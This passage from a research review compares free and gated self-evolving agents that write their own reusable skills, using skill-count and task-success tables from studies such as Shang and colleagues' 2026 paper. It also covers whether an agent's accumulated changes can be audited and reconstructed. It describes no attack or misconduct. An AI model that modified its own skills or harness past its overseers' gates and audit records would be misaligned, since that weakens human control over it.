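*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu et al., 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. An agent worked through 50 command-line tasks five times, writing down reusable skills after each round. One version kept every skill, while the other kept a skill only if it improved performance both on its own and in combination with the rest. The original agent, with three handwritten skills, solved 46% of the tasks.

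| Round | Solved, free version | Skills, free version | Solved, gated version | Skills, gated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

For three rounds, the gate made little difference. The free version then lost most of its gains, while the gated version kept improving. Removing the joint test lowered the gated version's final score to 64%, even though every skill had passed on its own. This is further evidence that approving changes individually is not enough.

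The evidence is limited. The scores come from the same tasks that supplied the skills, and with only 50 tasks the margins of error are wide. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, the original agent solved 57.5%, the free version 65.5% and the gated version 69.0%. Free change was clearly useful there too, and the gated version solved seven more tasks than the free one.

Selective repair recovered only part of the performance lost since round 3. Removing eight harmful skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points, and removing everything derived from them recovered 6.7. Shang and colleagues also argue that the damage is irreversible, but the model's weights never changed, so restoring a saved copy of the 105 skills from round 3 should bring back the earlier performance.

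Two other comparisons give different results on how much a gate matters. In *EvoOntology* (2026), a data-analysis agent scored 89.5% after modifying itself with a gate and 78.3% without one. It had started at about 81.8%, so changing without a gate made it worse. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* includes a run that recorded the gate's verdicts but ignored them. The gate flagged two of the three updates as harmful, yet on a separate set of tasks all three versions scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the starting score. Three updates may be too few for problems to accumulate, since the unconstrained agent in Shang and colleagues' study also seemed to be working well after three rounds.

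There is therefore little evidence so far that limits forfeit most of the gain, at least for gates that require evidence. The case for a strict limit on distance from the original is mostly untested. None of the three main studies (the self-healing layer, the test of Cai and colleagues' theory, and *SAHOO*) followed free and limited agents over a long period and compared both their usefulness and how well someone could reconstruct their changes. Shang and colleagues measured only task success. Auditing 37 skills would presumably be easier than auditing 179, and the self-healing layer records which case and which score justified each rule it keeps, but nobody has yet tested whether such records would be enough to explain a particular decision.
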